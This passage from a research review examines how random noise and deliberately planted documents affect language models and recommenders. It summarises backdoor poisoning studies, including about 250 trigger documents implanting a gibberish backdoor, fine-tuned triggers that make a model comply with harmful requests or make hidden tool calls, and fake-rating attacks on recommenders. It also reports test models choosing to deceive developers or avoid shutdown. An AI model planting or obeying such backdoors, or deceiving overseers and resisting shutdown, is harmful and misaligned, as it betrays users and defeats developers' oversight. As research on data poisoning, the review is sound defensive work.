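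The experiment with Gaussian noise tested this reasoning. Gaussian noise tokens come from a narrow range, so a model that learns the range can reach a loss of about 7.6 on this noise, compared with 10.8 on uniform noise. The higher p_n should make the noise less harmful to clean loss, and the model trained with 5% Gaussian noise did have a lower clean loss than the one trained with 5% uniform noise. But the Gaussian model had weaker features, so clean loss does not fully measure quality.

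The assumption is only approximately true. Random draws can produce any string, and a single random token could begin an ordinary sentence, but after ten tokens, the chance that a random passage matches real text is negligible. The experiment also made the noise easy to separate from the prose. Ru and colleagues appended the noise to the training set in one block, so almost every 1,024-token training passage was either all prose or all noise, whereas a real web page can have garbled characters in the middle of a readable paragraph.

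When random tokens follow ordinary prose, the two parts of the loss are no longer separable. If a share ε of the tokens in such contexts are random, the best possible model gives the right token only about 1 − ε times its former probability, and the loss rises by −ln(1 − ε). At 20% noise the rise is 0.22, nearly eight times that in the GPT-2 experiment. The same formula accounts for nearly all the damage to Peng and Jin's language model. The small effect of random text therefore depends heavily on the noise being in separate passages.

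### How quickly the damage shrinks

Experiments use noise shares of 1% to 50% because smaller ones have effects too small to measure. Working out the damage at lower shares requires a rule for how it shrinks. Halder and colleagues define the damage Δ as the perplexity of the contaminated model on clean text divided by that of its clean twin, minus 1, and find that it roughly follows a power law:

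Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

The exponent a determines how much dilution reduces the damage. The table starts from 10% damage at a 10% noise share and extrapolates to smaller shares.

| Exponent a | Damage at ε = 10% | Damage at ε = 1% | Damage at ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |

Cutting the share of noise tenfold cuts the damage 100-fold if the exponent a is 2, but only about 3.2-fold if a is 0.5. When a is below 1, each remaining piece of noise does more damage as noise becomes rarer. The premise that harm is at most proportionate to the share of noise can therefore fail at small shares even if it holds at large ones.

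Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on between 8.7 and 39.9 billion tokens of C4, a large collection of filtered web text. Their noise was short chat exchanges in which a fixed trigger phrase preceded a reply of 256 random bytes. In a second set of runs, the reply was a French translation of the opening of an English document. They wanted to measure general quality, so they used larger shares of noise than backdoor studies do, since a nearly constant number of documents may be enough for a backdoor. The trigger makes this noise less like accidental web garbage and should make it easier for a model to distinguish from clean text. Perplexity on clean text still rose with the share of either kind of noise.

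On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope a and an intercept set by C. In the runs with random bytes, the exponent was not a whole number, and both slope and intercept drifted during training. At the end of the planned training, both were higher in larger models. For example, if a hypothetical small model has C = 0.2 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 0.6 and a = 1.5, noise would harm the large model more at a 25% noise level (7.5% against 5%) but less at 1% (0.06% against 0.2%).

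Halder and colleagues used a formula to set how long each model trained, but the 39.9 billion tokens they list for the largest model are twice what the formula gives. Since the slope also changes with training time, some of the difference between that model and the smaller ones could come from its longer training rather than its size.

As a rough check, in the GPT-2 results a fourfold increase in noise, from 5% to 20%, increased the damage about fivefold, which implies an exponent of about 1.2. This estimate uses two rounded numbers from single runs, so an exponent of 1 is still plausible, but the estimate is well below 2.

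### Why a smooth loss gives an exponent of 2

An exponent of 2 is what standard theory predicts. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ. Its loss is θ² on clean text, which is best at θ = 0, and (θ − 1)² on noise, which is best at θ = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)²

The minimum is at θ = ε, so the noise shifts the parameter in proportion to its share of the data. But the clean loss at that point is ε², which is 0.01 at 10% noise and 0.0001 at 1% noise. The clean loss shrinks faster than the shift because its curve is flat at its lowest point.

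With many parameters, the shift is the −εH⁻¹g of the previous section. If G is the curvature of the clean test loss at the clean solution, Halder and colleagues show that the rise in test loss is

½ε² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

plus terms in ε³ and higher powers. Their proof requires that the losses be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near the solution, and that the curvature be positive in every direction. Damage can then contain only whole powers of ε, and the first power drops out because the slope at the optimum is zero.

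Real training can easily bring back the first power, because a model that stops training early, or whose test text differs slightly from its training text, isn't at the lowest point of the test loss. A small push then raises the test loss in direct proportion to its size, so the exponent a is 1. Since that is still a whole number, Halder and colleagues look for a fractional exponent in data with heavy tails, where very large values are rare but common enough to contribute much of the average.

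Consider a learner that estimates an average from such data and caps every value at a ceiling τ. The cap discards part of the genuine signal in the rare large values, but it also limits how far noise can pull the estimate. Suppose the lost signal is 1/τ and the pull of the noise is ετ. The two balance when τ = 1/√ε, and each is then √ε. The harm is proportional to the square of the total error, so it is proportional to ε. In general, if the lost signal shrinks as τ⁻ᵝ and the noise pulls with strength ετᵞ, balancing them gives

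a = 2β/(β + γ)

This exponent is below 2 whenever β is finite. As noise becomes rarer, the best ceiling rises, so each remaining piece of noise can have a larger effect, and the harm falls more slowly than ε².

Halder and colleagues then solve a simplified model in which each training example affects only one of many parameters. The chance of a value above t falls as t to the power −q, so a smaller q means a heavier tail. With many examples per parameter, every parameter gets about the same mix of clean and noisy examples, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. With only a few examples per parameter, most parameters get no noise, but a few get a noisy example and too little clean data to outweigh it. Reducing the noise makes such parameters rarer but doesn't reduce the damage to each one, and the exponent falls to q/(q + 2).

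At q = 2, these exponents are 1 and 0.5, and simulations reproduced the change from one to the other as data became scarcer. Dilution is therefore much weaker in this model when many of the things to be learned have only a few examples each, even if the dataset is enormous. The order reverses only for very heavy tails (q below about 1.24).

Halder and colleagues apply this to language models by treating training time as the ceiling. Training quickly settles the combinations of parameters that strongly affect the loss and slowly settles those that barely affect it. A longer run learns more of the clean signal in the slow combinations, but it also gives noise more time to act on them, along which even a weak pull moves the parameters far. The theory predicts an exponent near 1 early in training. The exponent should then fall towards 0 in small models and rise to a fraction between 1 and 2 in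 large ones.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than the mathematics. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of one 168-million-parameter model and found the heavy tail that the theory requires. They also assume that real training runs last about as long as the competing effects take to balance, and they leave confirming their assumptions to future work.

### Harm from noise and harm from missing text

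Noise can make a model worse by teaching it something wrong or by taking up training steps that would otherwise have gone to clean text. The experiments all include some of both.

| Experiment | Where the noise went | What happened to the clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | One block added at the end of the corpus | All of it stayed, but at 20% noise the model read it about 20 times instead of 25 |
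| Halder and colleagues | Short exchanges inserted between documents | All of it stayed in the dataset, but within a fixed token budget the model read less of it |
| Guo and colleagues | Random sequences in place of clean ones | The model read less of it, in proportion to the noise |

Scaling laws give a rough idea of what the missing text costs. The best-known one, the Chinchilla law of 2022, estimates loss as

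L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and the other symbols are fitted constants (β here is unrelated to the β above). Suppose B/Dᵝ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, which are plausible values for a small model. Removing 20% of the text and putting nothing in its place would raise the loss by about 0.035, and removing 5% would raise it by 0.008. The rises in the GPT-2 experiment were about 0.029 and 0.006.

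Missing text could explain most of that damage. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the GPT-2 models missed only a few passes over a corpus they had already trained on many times, and a repeated pass improves a model less than new text does. But Ru and colleagues also found that the gap in loss shrank further when they compared models that had taken the same number of steps on clean data. In Rolnick and colleagues' image experiments, too, losing correct examples did more harm than adding false ones.

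Displacement also affects the exponent. For small ε, the loss from missing text in this example is about 0.15ε, so displacement alone gives an exponent of 1. If the noise itself adds quadratic harm of, say, 1.5ε², total damage rises about 18-fold between 1% and 10% noise, and a line through those two points on a log-log plot has a slope of 1.26. A fractional exponent between 1 and 2 may therefore come from a mixture of these two effects, without heavy tails, but an exponent below 1 could not.

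A cleaner experiment would include a third model trained on the reduced amount of clean text, without noise. Comparing this model with the clean twin would measure the harm from missing text, and comparing it with the contaminated model would measure the harm from noise.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of data quality, Q, to the Chinchilla law, so that poor data act like a smaller amount of good data. The researchers injected several levels of noise into training data for machine translation and next-token prediction, and found that loss changed predictably with quality. The effective amount of data fell less than in proportion to quality, and the models tolerated moderate corruption. A developer could use such a law to judge whether cleaning the data or training a larger model is cheaper. Halder and colleagues object that the paper does not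 examine how the exponent changes during training or explain why it might be fractional.

### Preparing a model for noise

The way training begins can also change how much noise harms a model. Guo and colleagues trained models briefly on artificial sequences before showing them any natural text, a stage they call pre-pre-training. The sequences came from 1,000 small neural networks with random, untrained parameters. Each token depends on those before it, although the sequences look like noise. The researchers then trained the models on C4, with random sequences replacing up to half of the text.

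At every noise level, the prepared 160-million-parameter models ended with a lower loss than models trained from scratch, and the advantage grew with the noise. Prepared models with a billion parameters, tested over a narrower range of noise, ended with a loss 0.10 to 0.15 lower than unprepared ones. At 15% noise, a prepared model needed 49% fewer natural-text tokens to match an unprepared model's final loss. Its first stage used only 65 million tokens.

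The benefit also appeared when the noise was shuffled tokens or damaged spans within a passage, and on a part of the web corpus FineWeb that another model had rated as low quality. Starting with purely random tokens made almost no difference, and adding more ordinary C4 text made little difference.

Much of this gain probably has nothing to do with noise. Even complete immunity to 15% noise could hardly halve the amount of training text needed, and prepared models also did better on clean data. The part of the gain that grows with the noise is more relevant. Guo and colleagues found signs that unprepared models use earlier random tokens to predict later ones, although tokens drawn independently contain no information about each other. Prepared models gradually gave less weight to such connections during training. Some of the harm from random text may therefore come from the model wasting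 capacity on looking for patterns in it.

### Fluent errors

Random tokens are a poor substitute for false sentences. If a fifth of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and the rest with "Canberra", the context before both words is the same. A model that fits the data gives "Sydney" a probability of 20%, and its loss on "Canberra" rises from close to 0 to 0.22.

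If one token in 10,000 of a test set depended on a fact corrupted in this way, the average loss would rise by only about 0.00002, a tiny fraction of the variation between seeds. A model that always gives its most probable answer would still output Canberra, but one that samples from its probabilities would output Sydney one time in five. Fluent errors can therefore harm a model's answers more than gibberish does, while raising perplexity less.

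Ru, Halder, Guo and their colleagues did not test fluent false text, so their results give little reason to think it is as harmless as random noise. Ru and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that low-quality data can sharply reduce how much knowledge a model stores, sometimes by a factor of 20. They also contrast random noise with low-quality and synthetic text, which typically make a model worse the longer it trains on them.

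### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments has about 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens, while frontier models are far larger and train on trillions. Ru and colleagues argue that their result should carry over to larger models because their proof assumes nothing about a model's size or design. However, the proof concerns the best solution a model could reach, and they acknowledge that it does not cover how training gets there. The values of C and a that Halder and colleagues fitted change with model size and training time, so they cannot be applied directly to a model a thousand times larger.

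If 20% random text raises a frontier model's perplexity by 3%, as in the GPT-2 experiment, and filtering reduces random text to 0.1% of the training data, a rough upper estimate of the rise in perplexity is about 0.015% with an exponent of 1 and about 0.2% with an exponent of 0.5. Both increases are small enough that, for separate passages of gibberish, the dilution argument probably holds for average quality even if the more pessimistic exponent of 0.5 is right.

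Dilution is less reliable for rare subjects. Halder and colleagues caution that their law may not extend to very small shares of noise, where having few examples per parameter begins to matter. A corpus of trillions of tokens may contain only a handful of documents about a particular village or disease, so there is little clean text to dilute a few bad ones.

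## When the number of planted documents matters more than their share

Clean text is scarcest when a phrase appears in no clean document, and attackers deliberately create this situation when they plant a backdoor. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, so attacking a larger model would require proportionally more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus, which few could do.

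### Seventy-two models and 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by holding the number of planted documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions into each of these eight datasets and trained every combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

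The planted documents were designed to create a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 in perplexity already means the text is noticeably degraded.

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 planted documents and worked at every size with 250. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table comes from a chart published by the AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

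| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The share of planted documents was more than 20 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest, yet the smallest model had the weakest backdoor. With 500 planted documents, the backdoor's strength was hard to distinguish across the four model sizes.

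Anthropic's charts also show that the backdoor began to produce gibberish in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models after they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 planted documents. In the 600-million-parameter model, this took roughly 150 to 250, whether the model was training on half, all or twice the recommended amount of text. The runs with 100 planted documents ended before reaching that point.

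In experiments that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues varied the share directly. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Models trained on the same number of planted examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. Copies saved early, midway and at the end of Pythia's original training also learned the behaviour from about the same number of planted batches, even though they had already been trained on different amounts of clean text.

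When many planted examples fell into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive parameter updates on planted data, and a batch produces only one update however many planted examples it contains.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples. They repeated this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and also taught that model to switch to German. For the language switch, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

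"Near-constant" is not quite constant. For the German experiment, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of planted examples. As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. The k needed for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For 80% success, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises it by about a sixth. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same results. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. Across the settings they tried, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90.

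### Why clean text does not dilute a backdoor

Suppose n planted documents and m clean ones contain a certain kind of context, and the planted ones always continue it in the attacker's way while the clean ones never do. A model that fits the data perfectly gives the planted continuation a probability of

n / (n + m)

The formula does not include the rest of the corpus. The table shows the formula's results for 250 planted documents in a corpus of 100 million, so their share is 0.00025% throughout.

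| Clean documents with the same context | Planted share among them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

A backdoor trigger belongs in the top row because almost no clean text contains it. However large the corpus becomes, m stays near zero and almost nothing contradicts the planted pattern. Gibberish does limited harm because its contexts are separate from those of clean text, and the same separation keeps clean text from weakening a backdoor.

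For an ordinary subject, the number of honest documents, m, usually grows with the corpus. Doubling the amount of text roughly doubles the number of honest documents about volcanoes, for example, which roughly halves the share of a fixed number of false ones. In such cases, dilution works as usually argued.

The formula doesn't explain why 250 documents are enough and 100 are not. Each example changes the parameters only slightly, so the model needs some minimum number of them to learn the pattern. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any weakening from the extra clean text.

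If this account is right, a small number of clean examples should work well when they contradict the planted pattern. Souly and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 models that had learned to switch to German, using German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, whereas the more than 9,800 ordinary examples in the original dataset had not prevented the backdoor.

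The comparison is imperfect because the corrective examples came afterwards, and order matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the planted examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later training on clean data reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero after 100,000 examples. In Pythia's pretraining, further clean text weakened the language switch only slowly. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the planted examples, but they compared only three mixtures, too few to establish a rule. Clean text can therefore weaken a backdoor if it comes later, even though the same text mixed in with the planted examples barely weakens it.

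### What the 250 documents did not do

Each of the 250 planted documents contained hundreds of random tokens, yet the models' output stayed normal throughout training when the trigger was absent. This fits the power law for general damage, under which a share of 0.00016% would raise perplexity by only about 0.01%, even with the most pessimistic exponent. The 250-document result is therefore not evidence that floods of nonsense make models worse in general, although some campaigns have cited it that way.

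The perplexity of sampled text is a coarse measure that could miss a small decline. But for Pythia, Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with the original on eight standard benchmarks. The differences ranged from a loss of 1.0 percentage point to a gain of 0.6, with no consistent direction.

The results for the fine-tuned Llama model show why such comparisons need a control model fine-tuned without poison. The original model answered 95% of a set of easy science questions correctly, the poisoned model answered 75%, and a control fine-tuned on the same number of clean examples answered only 50%. The fine-tuning itself had caused the loss, perhaps because its examples had free-form answers while the test required the letter of the right option.

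### Planted text about a subject

Many false or one-sided texts have no trigger. They are about a product, a disease or a public figure, and may change the answer given to anyone who asks about that subject. The formula suggests that their effect depends on their number, which must be large enough for the model to learn the pattern, and on their share of the texts on that subject. No study has varied the two independently for an ordinary subject, but three have planted text about particular subjects and measured the effect.

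Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. They then turned the models into chatbots with two further stages of training. Three of their four attacks used a trigger. The fourth, without a trigger, tried to change the model's opinions on 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The planted dialogues always favoured the same side of each comparison, and in the factual ones they favoured the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

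After the further training, Zhang and colleagues tested the chatbots on wordings that had not appeared in the planted dialogues. Models of every size preferred the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did, by less than about 25 percentage points. The planted dialogues were a small share of the corpus, but probably a large share of the text on each subject. One-tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or about a million for each comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. Ordinary web text is unlikely to contain nearly that much on whether Citroën offers better roadside assistance than Renault. It contains a lot about Everest, but few direct comparisons with Mont Blanc. Zhang and colleagues did not count the competing text, so the share within each subject is a guess.

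Medical misinformation is a harder test of dilution, because honest medical text is plentiful. In a *Nature Medicine* experiment summarised in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone, where the researchers worked, also reports that the common open-source benchmarks for medical models could not detect the poisoning.

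The corpus was the Pile, a widely used public collection. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a reposted news article, the Pile mentioned each of the 60 medical topics under study more than 200,000 times on average. The researchers' larger attacks apparently replaced about half a percent of the mentions of the targeted topics, which would be around 1,000 per topic. The resulting models were far more likely to repeat the misinformation, and they also produced more harmful statements about untargeted medical topics.

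Even at a planted share of half a percent, a chatbot that samples its answers will sometimes repeat the minority view. A false claim stated outright may also have more influence than its share suggests when most honest mentions of a disease do not address the claim. The relevant m would then be the number of texts that contradict it, which could be much smaller than 200,000. The spread to other medical topics also shows that subjects have no sharp boundaries in a language model.

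### Text about AI and a model's default conduct

In the third study, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models on text about misbehaving AI systems makes them more likely to misbehave. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and changed only the text about AI. They then tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. For 2,671 of the scenarios, they had written synthetic documents about AI systems in similar situations. Each of these scenarios had roughly 2,800 documents in which the AI behaved acceptably and roughly 2,800 in which it misbehaved. They used the other 1,503 scenarios to test whether any effect would spread to situations the synthetic documents didn't cover.

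| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour had a modest effect, and only on matching scenarios. Random guessing between two options in balanced order would give 50%, so a model at 51% may have no preference. Documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect that carried over to the other scenarios. Share within the subject can't explain this difference, since both kinds made up about 1% of the training text.

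The row with most AI text removed is the most relevant to untargeted input. The people who wrote the web's news stories, essays and science fiction about AI did not coordinate, and few of them can have meant to influence a language model. Yet the model trained without most of that text made misaligned choices 14 to 18 percentage points less often. Much of this writing presents AI as dangerous, so its effects add up instead of canceling out. The amount was also substantial, since the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

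Timing also mattered. Tice and colleagues found a larger effect on the pretrained model when they added synthetic documents only in about the last tenth of training than when they added roughly ten times as many throughout. One could not have predicted this from either the total number of planted documents or their overall share.

Further training as a chatbot reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on additional documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended up making misaligned choices less often than the ordinary one, but adding such documents only late in training left a lasting increase.

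Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so the error bars in their charts show variation across question wordings, not across seeds. The seed is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%, but it could more easily explain a rise from 45% to 51%. The models also chose between two written options, which is different from taking an action.

### Larger models and harder behaviours

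The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained was far smaller than frontier models, which are also often trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic also says it is unclear how far the trend continues. The evidence for extrapolating is that the number of documents needed did not rise over a more than 20-fold range of model and corpus sizes, and the larger models seemed to need slightly fewer.

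Chatbots may learn to produce gibberish unusually easily. Zhang and colleagues found that planted text making up 0.001% of the corpus was enough to make chatbots produce gibberish after a trigger, but that 0.1% was not enough to make them comply with harmful requests. The models could not reliably write coherent answers to such requests even before any safety training, so the second attack may have failed more because of their limited ability than because of dilution.

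The required number seems to depend heavily on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. *SilentCall* concludes that the number of planted examples matters, rather than their share. However, the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a much weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. The clean examples did keep the behaviour tied to its trigger; with too few of them, the model also made the hidden calls when the trigger was absent.

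*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) is the most direct challenge to this claim. The study planted 250 documents in the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to make them behave harmfully when acting as agents. The attack's success rate was zero at all three sizes after each of three stages of further training.

This result contradicts the earlier one less directly than it seems to, because any of three differences between the experiments could explain the failure. The stated shares, such as 0.0003% of 15 billion tokens, imply that the 250 documents had only about 50,000 tokens in total, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues planted. The behaviour was also more complex, and the models went through further training before the test. Still, the result shows that 250 documents are not always enough.

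### Whether backdoors survive later training

A backdoor can harm users only if it lasts until developers release the model, and the evidence on whether backdoors last that long is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, triggered gibberish survived both further stages of training, for up to 100% of prompts. But when Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, the language switch almost vanished.

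That training was unusually well targeted because it corrected exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot choose examples to contradict it, and ordinary safety training may never address it. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors survived standard safety training more often in larger models. But Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so it is uncertain whether backdoors planted during pretraining would last as well.

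Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting chosen text into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents. The text has to survive filtering, which removes many planted comments, for example. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would enter a training set could simply make that page longer.

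## Random ratings and clicks in recommender systems

A recommender learns directly from its users, so anyone with an account can add to its training data, whereas a planted web page has to be crawled and pass filters before a language model can learn from it. Researchers were testing how false ratings affect recommenders long before they tested poisoned text.

### Profiles full of random ratings

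Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, added fake users to data from MovieLens, a film site run by their research group. The data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 people. Every fake user rated every film. In some runs, they all gave the highest score to the same 22 films, and in others they gave those films the lowest. Each of the 22 films had between zero and 2,654 real ratings.

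The fake users came in two types. A RandomBot drew its ratings of the other films from a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, matching MovieLens ratings as a whole. An AverageBot centred its rating of each film on that film's own average, so its ratings broadly matched the public's view of which films were good.

The researchers tested two recommendation methods. The user-based method finds the 20 most similar people who have rated a film, and adds their average enthusiasm for it to the user's average rating. The item-based method finds the 20 films most similar to it that the user has rated, and averages the user's ratings of them. The table shows the results with 100 fake users promoting the 22 films. It uses top-40 lists because half of all searches for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films.

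| Method | Fake users | Rise in predicted rating of the 22 films | How many of the 22 appear in an average top 40 | Rise in average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | RandomBots | 0.83 | from 0.57 to about 10 | 0.009 |
| User-based | AverageBots | 1.30 | from 0.57 to about 11.5 | 0.019 |
| Item-based | RandomBots | 0.07 | from 0.24 to about 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Item-based | AverageBots | 0.47 | from 0.24 to about 0.5 | 0.010 |

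These were targeted attacks, because all the bots pushed the same 22 films. But a RandomBot's ratings of the other 3,382 films were close to pure noise, and the last column measures the overall harm. The 100 bots were only 1.3% of accounts but contributed about 340,000 ratings, a quarter of the total. With a quarter of the ratings random, the average error rose by less than 0.01 stars, on a site that showed predictions to the nearest half star. On this measure, the result strongly supports the dilution argument.

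Lam and Riedl add that some of the increases in error were as large as the differences researchers often consider significant when comparing algorithms, but they doubt that users would notice.

### Why chance resemblance can be enough

Random profiles resemble few real people, which should limit their influence. That explanation fits the item-based results, but RandomBots moved the user-based method's predictions for the chosen films by 0.4 to 0.8 stars.

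The user-based method measured similarity by the correlation between two people's ratings of the films they had both rated, and ignored anyone whose correlation with the user was below 0.1. Suppose a user has rated 100 films. Her correlation with a random profile is zero on average, but it varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√100, or 0.1. About 16 of every 100 RandomBots will therefore pass the threshold.

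Whether those 16 matter depends on how many real people rated the film and how similar they are to the user. Hundreds of real people may have rated a popular film, and if 20 of them are closer to the user than any bot, the bots have no effect. A film with 17 real ratings has at most 17 real neighbours, which leaves places for bots. The method also divides by the neighbours' total similarity, so even weak neighbours determine the prediction when there are no strong ones. AverageBots do better because most people partly share the general opinion of which films are good.

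The item-based method predicts a user's rating of a film by averaging her own ratings of similar films, so bots can affect the prediction only by changing which of her films count as similar. Two films are similar if the same people tend to rate both above or both below their personal averages. A RandomBot that promotes a film rates it well above the bot's own average and rates the others at random, so its contributions to similarity are positive about as often as negative and should largely cancel. An AverageBot gives high ratings to both the promoted film and popular favourites, which makes them count as more similar.

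This kind of cancellation isn't exact. When RandomBots gave the 22 films the lowest score, item-based predictions for those films rose slightly, and Lam and Riedl could not explain why.

If the bots had rated the 22 films at random too, they would have had no common direction, but they would still have taken places from real neighbours. Suppose random profiles hold a share s of the total similarity in a neighbourhood, and the real neighbours rate a film d stars above their own averages. The predicted rating is then, on average,

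the user's own average + (1 − s)d

If s is 0.5, a film that should be predicted at one star above a user's average is predicted at only half a star above it. Random profiles thus pull predictions for little-known films towards the user's average, and more random profiles would raise s further.

### People who disagree with themselves

Real ratings are noisy even when nobody is trying to mislead the system. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, asked people to rate the same films several times. The root mean square difference (the square root of the average squared difference) between a person's ratings was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on which sets of ratings they compared.

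This inconsistency limits how accurate any recommender can appear to be. Suppose a rating is the person's settled opinion plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Even a system that knew every opinion exactly would miss the recorded ratings by σ. For any other system,

(measured error)² = σ² + (error about the opinion)²

Said, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Users and Noise*, call the lower limit the "magic barrier" and estimated it for a commercial film recommender.

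The repeated ratings allow a rough estimate of σ. The difference between two ratings contains two independent errors, so its variance is 2σ², and differences of 0.56 to 0.82 imply a σ of about 0.39 to 0.58. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009, had an error of about 0.857. If Netflix customers were as inconsistent as the people in the experiment, their inconsistency accounted for between a fifth and just under half of the winner's squared error.

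Natural noise in the test ratings also hides part of the damage from random input, much as contaminated test text does for a language model. If σ is 0.5 and a system's error in predicting people's opinions is 0.7, the measured error is 0.86. If random input then raises the error in predicting opinions by 10%, the measured error rises by only about 7%, to 0.92.

Some natural errors are correlated. Someone in a bad mood may give low ratings to everything they see that day, including genres they usually like. Such moods may average out over millions of people, but that person's profile still contains a run of errors in the same direction. Comparing someone's ratings from two occasions misses permanent habits, such as always rating generously, although many recommenders correct for these separately.

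In *Rate It Again* (2009), Amatriain and colleagues found that asking people to rate films a second time made recommendations more accurate. This sometimes helped more than asking them to rate films they had not rated.

### Tests with injected clicks

Newer experiments mostly use implicit feedback and add false clicks directly to the training data. In *Eval4DiRec*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared conventional recommenders with diffusion recommenders, which learn by corrupting a user's record and then reconstructing it. They recorded random unchosen items as chosen, at noise ratios from 10% to 50%. If the ratio is relative to the number of real interactions, a 50% ratio makes a third of the training data false.

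Accuracy, measured by recall in the top 20, fell for every method as noise increased, though less for diffusion models. All the real interactions stayed in the data, so missing data cannot explain this fall, although it could explain much of the damage to language models. In a separate test, removing 10% to 50% of the real interactions also reduced accuracy, again less for diffusion models.

A random click attaches to a real user and a real item, unlike a page of gibberish, which stays in a separate context. In most datasets, both the user and the item have short records. The benchmark's processed data from the review site Yelp contain about 359,000 interactions with 47,700 businesses, which leaves about five per business for training. Uniform noise at a ratio of 50% would add two or three false interactions per business, which could match the number of real ones for a little-known business.

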